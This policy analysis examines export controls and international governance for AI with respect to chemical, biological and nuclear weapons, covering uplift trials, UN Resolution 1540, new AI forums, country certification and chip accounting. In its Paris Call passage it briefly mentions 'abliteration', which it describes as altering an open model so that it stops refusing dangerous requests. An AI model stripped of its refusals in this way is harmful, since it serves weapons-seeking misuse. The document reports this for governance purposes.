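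The statements do not explain what benefits participants had in mind, but AI could help with licensing. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes a South Korean system that initially classifies large numbers of items for nuclear plants. Few other licensing authorities have announced anything similar. Brockmann and Héau suggest that members use the group to share experience with such tools.

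### Why a broader entry is difficult

Brockmann considers the Australia Group the most consistent of the regimes at agreeing on changes to control lists. It still needs consensus and meets at most twice a year, and observers also blame a lack of high-level political support for its slow response to new technologies. Governments may hesitate to define a technology whose characteristics are still changing, or to restrict research and trade they want to encourage.

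When members consider a new entry, they look at four published factors, which the Australia Group describes as a non-exhaustive framework:

- whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether it has significant potential for such use;
- whether a control would hinder weapons programmes;
- whether a control would be practical to implement and enforce.

A powerful design tool might well satisfy the second factor. It would meet the last two less well if comparable tools are already free to download, since the public-domain exemption would exempt those tools from control. Members could remove the condition that ties the software entry to a machine, but an entry for software "capable of designing" a working gene would cover ordinary programs that biology students use. A workable entry would need to describe the dangerous capability more narrowly and include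 a test that a developer could run before export.

A milder option is for members to add AI design tools to the "awareness raising guidelines" at the end of the biological equipment list. These guidelines cover a few items, such as certain agricultural drones. Experts want industry to know that these items could be misused, although they are not on the control list. Adding AI design tools might prompt developers to report suspicious customers, but it would not help with someone who downloads a tool anonymously.

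### How much AI helps a novice

The case for new controls depends partly on "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with other resources. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested for uplift among 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a set of methods for producing viruses from genetic material.

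The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group with internet access or to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. All participants received four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. They could read online forums but could not post questions, so they had no human guidance.

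Access to the models did not significantly improve participants' ability to complete the tasks, though it modestly improved their progress on intermediate steps, according to the summary in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, so the models may still have helped. But the result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

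Novices improved much more on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight task sets had results from experts using the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so participants were not getting the most out of them.

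These results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models do not explain the difference. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since a beginner can copy a correct answer from the screen, but laboratory technique takes practice.

Other trials are smaller and hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one that reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The trials used different methods, so the later result may not mean that models are becoming more helpful.

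Evidence on models from 2026 is thinner. The developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing rival, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus and assessing their plans against 14 indicators. The comparison suits a release decision because it shows what Beam would add to the help already available. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

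For now, the evidence supports keeping strict controls on pathogens and equipment, since novices seem to struggle with practical work. It is less reassuring about governments, which can hire trained biologists. The 2026 review suggests that even people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trials tested general language models and did not measure how much a specialised design tool helps an expert, which members would most need to know before listing such a tool.

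### One treaty with inspectors and one without

All members of the Australia Group belong to the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks declared facilities and verifies the destruction of weapons. The OPCW is still uncovering the former Syrian government's secret programme. On 24 May 2026 its Director-General reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment, according to the Australia Group.

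Inspectors can look for a chemical weapon even if an AI model helped its makers learn to produce it, because their chemicals and equipment could still provide evidence. The OPCW does not license AI models, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions apply to listed chemicals. But the organisation has begun to address AI in its public work, including in a June 2026 article for chemical industry professionals in the Chaudfontaine Newsletter.

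Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids member states to transfer biological weapons to anyone, or "in any way to assist" a state in making or acquiring them, as Brockmann and Héau recount. That is broad enough to cover a government that knowingly gives a design model to another country's weapons programme, even if the model is on no control list. But the convention has only a small support unit and no inspectorate, and no other international body routinely checks whether governments comply. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

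In Article X of the same treaty, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. A country that wants AI tools for vaccine research could cite that article against a broad export control.

Since the 2022 review conference, a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Its agenda includes verification and a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. Such a mechanism could give governments a shared assessment of AI design tools, and the Australia Group could use that assessment when drafting a control list entry. Verification would be harder than for chemical weapons, because vaccine and food producers use much of the same equipment as a biological weapons programme.

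## Security Council Resolution 1540 and states outside the regimes

Most UN members belong to none of the supplier regimes and have not promised to follow their lists. They must still control exports under UN Security Council *Resolution 1540*, which requires every state to have "appropriate effective" controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members without their individual consent. A government with no export controls at all is therefore in breach of international law, whereas the Wassenaar lists are only politically binding.

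Many states had little influence on the text of Resolution 1540. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members debated an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution did not authorise force and that its effect would depend largely on whether a monitoring committee and supportive states could get other states to carry it out.

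### What states must do

The resolution chiefly targets terrorists and traffickers. States may not support any non-state actor that tries to acquire these weapons, and their laws must prohibit such attempts and any help with them. A non-state actor is anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes companies and lone scientists as well as armed groups.

The paragraph on domestic controls is broader because it requires states to prevent proliferation in general and does not mention non-state actors. A licensing office should therefore also examine a sale to a foreign government's laboratory.

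Suppose a trader in Panama arranges to ship a drum of nerve agent precursor from India through a Kenyan port to a buyer elsewhere. India needs export controls, including a check on the end user. Kenya needs controls on transit and on trans-shipment, the transfer of cargo from one ship to another. Panama needs a way to stop illicit brokering. All three must also have penalties for violations and controls on financing and transporting such exports.

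When model weights are sent as a file, India can still require a licence, but Kenya can do very little because the file may cross its network unnoticed. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does not mention electronic transfers. Resolution 2325 of 2016 encourages states to control access to intangible transfers of technology but does not require them to do so.

The Council required states to have export controls but did not require a particular list of items to control. It only called on states to develop control lists "when necessary".

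### Is an AI model "related material"?

States must control exports of the weapons themselves, their means of delivery and "related materials". Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are either on national control lists or "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements".

Model weights trained on a company's confidential centrifuge designs seem to be related material under the resolution, so the company's government has to control their export. To qualify, the weights must first count as technology. The resolution does not define that term, but the weights probably meet the regimes' definition, discussed earlier. The argument is weaker if officials classify the weights as software, which the resolution does not mention. A relevant arrangement must also cover the technology, and the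 Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists cover technology for enrichment. Finally, it must be possible to use the weights in producing a nuclear weapon, which is clearly the case.

Resolution 1540 is probably best read as treating the regime lists as a guide to what appropriate controls look like, without making every entry binding on every state. A state outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group could object that treating the group's voluntary list as binding would turn it into law for governments that had no say in it. But if only a state's own commitments counted, it could avoid most of its duty under the resolution by joining no regime and listing no items.

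The resolution also does not specify whose "national control lists" count. It makes more sense for each state to be bound by its own list than by every country's, because otherwise the United States could add to Kenya's duties by publishing a new entry. On that view, an AI chip that could be used in weapons work could be related material for France, which must control it under the EU list, but not for Kenya.

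This reading does not extend to a general chatbot, which no regime lists, or to most open-weight models. SIPRI's *Intangible transfers of technology and software* (2024) notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime has the usual exemptions for basic research and the public domain. Since 2003 that regime's guidelines have also had a catch-all clause for unlisted items that may be intended for delivery systems. A lawyer could therefore argue that a chatbot supplied to a known missile programme is "covered" by an arrangement, but the argument works only if the supplier knows who the customer is. It would also make ordinary goods such as cement related materials if the programme ordered them.

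Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, reads the resolution more narrowly and says it seems to exclude all dual-use technology because its provisions concern the specific purpose of proliferation. That is hard to reconcile with the words "could be used" in the definition, or with the regimes' lists, which include many dual-use goods. The gap for AI models exists because the lists omit most of them. Punzi argues more convincingly that an autonomous AI system can be a "means of delivery" if it was designed to deliver these weapons.

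Resolution 1540 gives governments a simpler basis for acting against someone who knowingly uses a model to help terrorists make a chemical weapon. It requires them to prohibit such assistance in any form, so a prosecutor would not need to show that the model or its answers were on a control list. This does not help when the developer does not know what a user intends.

### Reports, matrices and requests for help

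Each state sends the 1540 Committee a first report on its laws. The committee's experts enter the measures in a matrix, a standard table of what the resolution requires for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its entries include brokering, penalties and intangible transfers. An empty cell may mean a law is missing, though the committee does not treat the matrix as a test of compliance. The state can then ask for help or write a voluntary action plan.

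As of October 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025). The United Nations recorded the same total when Mozambique submitted its first report, during a review that ended in 2022, so the number has not risen since. The chair told the Council that 39 states had submitted a total of 48 action plans by November 2025.

The number of reports makes implementation look better than it is. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013. It also says that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export control legislation, more than twenty years after the Council made such controls compulsory.

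When a state asks for help, the committee tries to match the request with an offer from another government or an organisation, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024) explains. The UN's counter-terrorism office has been a registered provider since 2019, according to UNOCT (2025). In August 2025 the chair reported 33 requests from 24 states. In April 2026, for example, more than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions spent two days working on a national plan at a workshop that Germany paid for.

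### When a state does nothing

The committee has few options if a government ignores it. It wrote to the eight missing states in June 2024 and again in September 2025, and its chair met with several of them, but the number did not change. Its experts visit countries by invitation. The committee can report to the Security Council, which said in 2004 that it would take "further decisions" if necessary. The Council could impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoed them. But sanctions would make little sense against a poor country whose main difficulty is having nobody to draft the law.

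Disputes among the committee's members hinder even the training and outreach. In 2025 they revised the annual work programme six times without agreeing on it. The British diplomat Laura Navalta told UNODA's newsletter that the 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because it deliberately avoided areas that could cause disagreement. In March 2026 the committee still had no chair for the year, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

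The experts' proposals also go through a no-objection procedure, which lets one member stop the experts from attending an event. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee amid Growing Weapons of Mass Destruction Concerns*, a summary of the Council's August 2025 debate, records a US complaint that Russia had kept the experts away from events on sensitive topics, such as the development of synthetic pathogens. Russia replied that the committee must stay within its mandate and should not take up subjects such as digital development and information security. Russia has a point about the mandate, since the Council created the committee to monitor one resolution, but it could use the same objection to block almost any discussion of AI models.

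### What UN bodies have said about AI

The Council has given the committee some grounds to discuss AI. Punzi notes that its resolutions of 2016 and 2022 refer to the risk that states and non-state actors will use rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation. In the August 2025 debate, Algeria said that AI had intensified the terrorist threat. South Korea wanted the committee to consider whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, still covered new technology adequately.

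A revised template could include a question on whether a country's law applies to downloads of model weights and to remote access. The question would create no new duty, and the answers would show which governments have considered the issue. The committee's next comprehensive review is due by December 2027, but work on updating the matrices has already begun. The committee asked states for new information by the end of May 2026, so any change to the template may come too late for this review.

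Most of the UN's work on the subject takes place outside the committee. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* describes a project on emerging technology that the disarmament office and British universities started in September 2025. Participants at a June 2026 symposium discussed how AI, intangible transfers and services sold online are changing proliferation risks. They were still commenting on article proposals, so the project had not yet produced advice that a licensing office could use.

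The disarmament office has also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled items and spot suspicious exports. In June 2026 the office was still looking for partners and money. Small licensing offices would probably benefit most, because they lack the expert time that classification takes, but they would also be the least able to notice the tool's mistakes.

UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, publishes a journal about the resolution, and its *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* covered AI and other emerging technologies. An earlier article, Kim's *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how licensing officials assess risk. Officials normally consider the item, its destination, the stated end use and the end user. Kim argues that AI makes the first three less informative.

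The item is hard to define. In 2020 the United States tried to control some software for analysing satellite images, partly by specifying a type of neural network. Companies objected that this merely described a technique used by many of them, including ride-hailing firms. The stated end use is unreliable because a customer can retrain a model. In one study that Kim cites, researchers used a set of infrared images to adapt a daytime surveillance model for use at night, and they did not need the original training data. The destination matters less if the customer can rent computing power in another country.

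Officials therefore have to concentrate on who the customer is. Kim worries that governments will disagree about this, except for well-known terrorist groups, and that a resolution about non-state actors will gradually come to be used against rival states. Some governments had similar fears in 2004. The objection is legally weak, because the resolution itself requires end-user controls, but it is more convincing as a political warning. If a foreign ministry dominates the licensing process, a refused buyer may reasonably suspect that it was refused more because of its nationality than because of any weapons programme.

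### The dispute over peaceful technology

China and many developing countries complain that a few suppliers decide which technology everyone else may buy. Several treaties support part of their case. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise, described earlier. The preamble to Resolution 1540 also affirms that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but adds that states should not use peaceful goals as a cover for proliferation.

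In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses, which urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations. Most Western governments voted against it. The Assembly adopted a second resolution on the subject a year later. Both resolutions put pressure on suppliers, but neither is binding, so suppliers are not obliged to license anything.

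In the August 2025 debate, Pakistan warned the regimes against "cartelization" and proposed a UN working group, open to all states, that would promote fair access to technology and take up cases in which suppliers had refused a sale. The United States accused China of spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade and of blocking the committee's 2025 programme on that basis. China rejected the accusation.

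Suppliers also argue that controls make trade possible, because a company can sell sensitive equipment more readily if its government has checked the buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members rarely refuse exports to NPT parties, which partly supports this argument, but refusals do not include sales that companies abandoned or buyers who never applied. A low refusal rate also does not address the complaint that most countries have no vote on the rules.

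Pakistan's history helps explain the suppliers' caution. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network became public knowledge shortly before the Council adopted Resolution 1540.

The suppliers' case is strongest for items that few civilian buyers need, such as a model trained on secret enrichment designs. It is much weaker for AI chips, which have many civilian buyers and which the United States controls largely to hold back Chinese companies. If suppliers defend controls on both as non-proliferation, China can more easily dismiss both as commercial policy.

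A working group like the one Pakistan wants would let every country state its views, but it would probably have little effect on individual sales. Governments often refuse licences because of intelligence they would not share with the whole UN membership, which includes the buyer's government. They could more easily publish anonymous figures on what they refuse and why. Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that NPT members were still divided over peaceful uses in November.

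### Adopting the lists without joining

A government outside a regime can adopt its rules. The simplest way is to copy the control list into national law, as Singapore and Malaysia have largely done with the EU's list. A government can also formally adhere to the regime by declaring that it will follow the guidelines as well as the list. For the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it makes this declaration in a letter to the head of the IAEA.

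NPT members have encouraged this for decades. In 1990 a committee of the review conference urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's conditions for nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty, according to documents reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Zangger Committee began an outreach programme for non-members in 2001.

Adherence sometimes leads to membership. India promised in 2008 to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. It joined the missile regime in 2016 but is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which developing countries criticise as exclusive. China has been the main opponent of India's admission, on the grounds that India has not signed the NPT.

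For a state with few specialists, copying a regime's control list is also a practical way to carry out Resolution 1540. The list gives officials specific thresholds instead of the vague phrase "related materials", and using it makes it harder for buyers refused elsewhere to turn to that state. But an adherent has no vote on changes to the list and may not see the members' confidential notices of refused licences, so it could approve a sale that a member had refused a week earlier. It also has to update its copy as the lists change each year, which is laborious.

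States that copy the regimes' control lists also copy their omissions. No regime list covers the weights of a general AI model, so wider adherence would not add controls on them. But the EU list now includes some AI chips, so a country that copies the whole list will control those chips even if it has never taken part in a Wassenaar meeting.

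## New AI forums and proposals for an inspection agency

Since 2023, governments have created several AI forums. None of them keeps a control list or can require a licence for a chip or a model. Some could still help licensing officials by testing what models can do or passing on warnings.

| Body | Task | Members | Most it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess research on AI's risks and benefits | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | An annual report that may not prescribe policy |
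| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss how to govern AI | All UN members; companies, academics and civil society take part | A summary by its co-chairs |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Guide developers of advanced AI | Seven countries and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct and reports from companies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Develop methods for testing models | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Joint tests and shared methods |
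| Paris Call | Coordinate evaluation and incident reporting | Nine governments and nine companies | Published test results and alerts |

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. The Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This partly answers the complaint that a few suppliers make the rules, although taking part in the Dialogue doesn't give a country a vote on any control list. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which fits poorly with export controls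 because officials mostly want to know whether a civilian product will end up in a weapon.

The G7 is small enough to act quickly, and several of its members make chips or chipmaking equipment. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to protect model weights from theft, one kind of unauthorised transfer. But it has no procedure for settling disputes over access. France's President Macron could raise the American order against Anthropic at the Evian summit, but he had no body to appeal to.

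The network of national institutes may be the most useful of these bodies to a licensing office. Officials who must test a model before classifying it could trust the results more if several governments used the same method. However, a safety test would not settle the classification. It might show that a model gives dangerous advice about chemistry, but under export law the classification depends on whether the advice contains information tied to a listed item.

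### The Paris Call

Macron's Paris Call dates from 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains its text and lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

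The signers promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers also promise to have a way of shutting down models "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

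The declaration mentions "abliteration", which means altering an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers acknowledge this risk but also want to preserve the benefits of open weights, and they accept no limit on publishing them. Such a limit would have been hard to agree on, since the signers include Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, and Mistral, which publishes some of its own.

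The call's provisions on warnings could cover cases that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's denial notices miss. If a French developer closed the account of a user who kept asking for centrifuge designs, it could report the case to governments and other companies as one of the "precursor signals of serious harm". But the signers have agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this, and they set no deadline. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

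### A framework within a year

Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

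The proposal does not mention export licences, but participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would depend on them. The pools would give countries in the Global South a basic level of computing power. Most of the chips would probably be American designs, so the plan would need the US government's cooperation. The pools could also form part of a bargain in which countries accept inspection in return for chips. The NPT is based on a similar exchange of safeguards for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

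A Secretary-General can only ask governments to meet the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade them.

There is some support for going further. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model passes a capability threshold. The signers included the Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, but not the United States, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. They therefore could not on their own have withheld most AI chips from a country that refused inspection.

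Some AI companies also want international rules. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for systems that let states assess and verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These companies have an interest in the outcome because a common standard would also apply to their foreign competitors. The US government seemed to prefer a lighter approach. That same month, President Trump had several technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

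### Certifying countries

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" disagree about whom the agency would inspect. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Its main model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits whether each government supervises its airlines properly, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

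To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators license:

- models trained with more than 10^24 operations;
- the companies that train such models;
- data centres with more than 1,000 data-centre chips.

The data centres would have to account for every such chip they bought and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The thresholds for models and data centres are fairly consistent with each other. A thousand H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, so a smaller centre would need longer than that to train a model that requires a licence.

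The figure for models looks low today. It is one hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights, and a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would reach it. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure as algorithms became more efficient.

### How certification would affect a chip sale

If a data centre in Vietnam ordered 5,000 AI chips from an American seller, the organisation would already have examined Vietnam's laws and its regulator. American officials would refuse the export licence if the organisation had withheld a certificate from Vietnam, however respectable the buyer was. If Vietnam had a certificate, they would still carry out their ordinary review and could refuse the licence.

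Nuclear suppliers already treat full IAEA safeguards similarly, requiring them for a sale but not guaranteeing one to buyers that have them. Chip-exporting countries could require the certificate in their licensing rules without giving the organisation any power to block a shipment.

If Vietnam later stopped enforcing its rules, it would lose the certificate and could not buy more chips, but the 5,000 it already had would keep working. The threat of losing the certificate would therefore be strongest against a country still building up its data centres, and would grow as old chips became obsolete.

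Certified countries would also refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified ones. The import ban would put pressure on countries that make their own chips, but it would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a gearbox whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues say that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control frameworks would have to keep evolving to deal with it.

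The proposal's cleverest feature is that certification could require a country to adopt these trade restrictions. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own access. This would make punishing violators the default, so governments would need political will to spare a violator rather than, as is usual, to punish one. The weakness is that the system could collapse if a few large markets left.

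National regulators would inspect their own companies, though a small country could ask the organisation to do it. This arrangement is meant to protect trade secrets. An international inspector in a leading AI laboratory might learn how to build its models, just as some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. But the arrangement would also give international staff the least access to the companies with the most important models. Nuclear safeguards have a similar weakness, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily.

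Other proposals would oversee companies more directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty that sets a computing power threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the developers' models, information security and management. Under stricter proposals, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the cap.

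All these plans depend on computing power because it is easier to observe than an algorithm. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing hardware as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. Governments could control where chips go, or manufacturers could design chips that help monitor or restrict their own use.

### The nuclear material balance

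Trager and colleagues compare tracking chips to the way the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. The comparison is worth testing, because nuclear accounting rests on a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Plant operators regularly close their books, measure what they have and compare it with the amount expected from their records. The table shows the equation applied to invented figures for a plutonium plant, a data centre and a developer whose model a thief has secretly copied.

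| | Plutonium plant | Data centre | Developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 kg | 10,000 chips | 1 copy |
| Receipts | 45 kg | 2,500 chips | 0 |
| Removals | 40 kg | 600 chips | 0 |
| Closing stock | 122 kg | 11,650 chips | 1 copy |
| Unaccounted for | 3 kg | 250 chips | 0 |

The missing 3 kilograms of plutonium do not prove theft. Some may be stuck in pipes, and every measurement has an error. If the combined standard error is 2 kilograms, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one balance in fifteen. If the error is half a kilogram, chance is not a plausible explanation, and inspectors would want another.

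The IAEA's benchmark for the amount of plutonium that might be enough for a bomb is 8 kilograms. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten times the benchmark. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can get stuck in pipes, and they can carry serial numbers. If 250 chips are missing, either the records are wrong or someone has moved them, and the serial numbers identify which ones to look for. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring an ownership registry for this purpose.

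It is less clear how many missing chips should cause alarm. The missing 250, if they were H200s, could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. That is three times the licensing threshold in the 2023 proposal, but they would need 32 years to reach 10^26 operations. This number would also have to change as chips improved, whereas the danger of a kilogram of plutonium has not changed since 1957. An agency would probably do better to set its limit in total computing power than in number of chips.

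If a smuggler delivers 1,000 chips to a secret data centre, the declared books still balance, because nobody reports receiving or holding the chips. To find them, inspectors would have to start from the manufacturers' sales records and look for chips that no declared buyer had received. This is feasible because few companies make advanced AI chips, but it works best for new chips. The tens or hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already brought into China would be missing from the opening stock.

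Even a perfect count of chips would not show how they had been used. Plutonium moved into a warhead is missing from the store, but a chip used to train a prohibited model can still be in its rack when an inspector arrives. An agency would therefore need evidence of what data centres had run on their chips, such as records of large training runs that it could check against the finished models. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to confirm that a developer ran a licensed project on the hardware it had declared.

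### Why the equation fails for model weights

The equation works for plutonium and chips because they are physical objects, so removing any of them reduces the stock. The thief in the example copied the developer's model and left the original in place, so the balance was zero and an inspector would have found nothing wrong.

Legal exports cause trouble as well. If the developer sends the weights to a licensed partner abroad and records one removal, it still has its own copy:

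1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1

The books now show one copy too many, although nobody has broken a rule. The developer could correct this by recording the duplicate as a receipt before sending it, which would bring the balance back to zero. But that relies on people declaring the copies they make, which a thief would not do.

Better inspection would not solve the problem of counting copies of a model. An inspector can calculate a file's digital fingerprint and confirm that it matches the licensed model, but that does not show how many other copies exist. A stolen copy would also have a different fingerprint after a little further training. For a model whose weights are openly available, there is no meaningful inventory to measure at the end of an accounting period.

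An agency could still inspect how a developer protects its weights, review the logs of who had access to them, and track the chips needed to run them. A mass service needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but a weapons laboratory with a few dozen engineers might need only one or two servers. Tracking chips would therefore do more to prevent the mass use of a stolen model than its use by a small weapons programme, which is what non-proliferation controls are mainly meant to prevent.

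### Grossi's doubts and the case for an agency

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is not enthusiastic about global control of AI. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He saw no sense in putting all this "in one bag" and pretending to manage it (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to obtain minimum guarantees by working with leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

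RIA's headline that Grossi opposed global control of AI goes further than the remarks RIA quotes. *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, more cautiously describes him as sceptical. But it relies on the same interview, so it does not independently confirm the remarks.

Grossi also had a reason to be careful. La Nación's *Grossi expuso su visión de la ONU en una columna* (2026) shows that he was running to succeed Guterres, and the appointment requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. A rival candidate, the diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, was less cautious and called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas.

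Part of Grossi's argument has support elsewhere. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that the recurring mistake in AI governance is trying to govern "AI" as a whole instead of the few points where national systems collide. Trade in advanced chips is arguably such a point, so the foundation's view is more an argument for a narrow agency than against having one.

Supporters can also reply that inspectors need not understand every algorithm, because under the certification plan they would judge whether a country's regulator did its job. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. UN Today disagrees, arguing that verification is close to impossible because AI is so hard to define and measure, and prefers that major powers agree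 on thresholds and incident reporting. The balance equation suggests that each side is partly right, since auditors can verify a stock of chips but not that a model has never been copied.

Guarantees from companies would be quicker to arrange than a treaty, as Grossi's approach implies, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Anthropic made its promises to the US government in June 2026 only after the order against its models. The IAEA's work with nuclear companies also depends on agreements with their governments.

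The political objection is harder to answer. The nuclear powers have usually shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and Trager and colleagues concede that powerful states' interests in AI diverge more. They suggest that a smaller group could start and admit others later. But given the purpose of its chip controls, the United States would be unlikely to accept a certificate that entitled China to buy chips. Making the certificate necessary but not sufficient for a sale would avoid that problem, but it would give China much less reason to take part, since the United States could still refuse to sell it chips after it accepted inspection.
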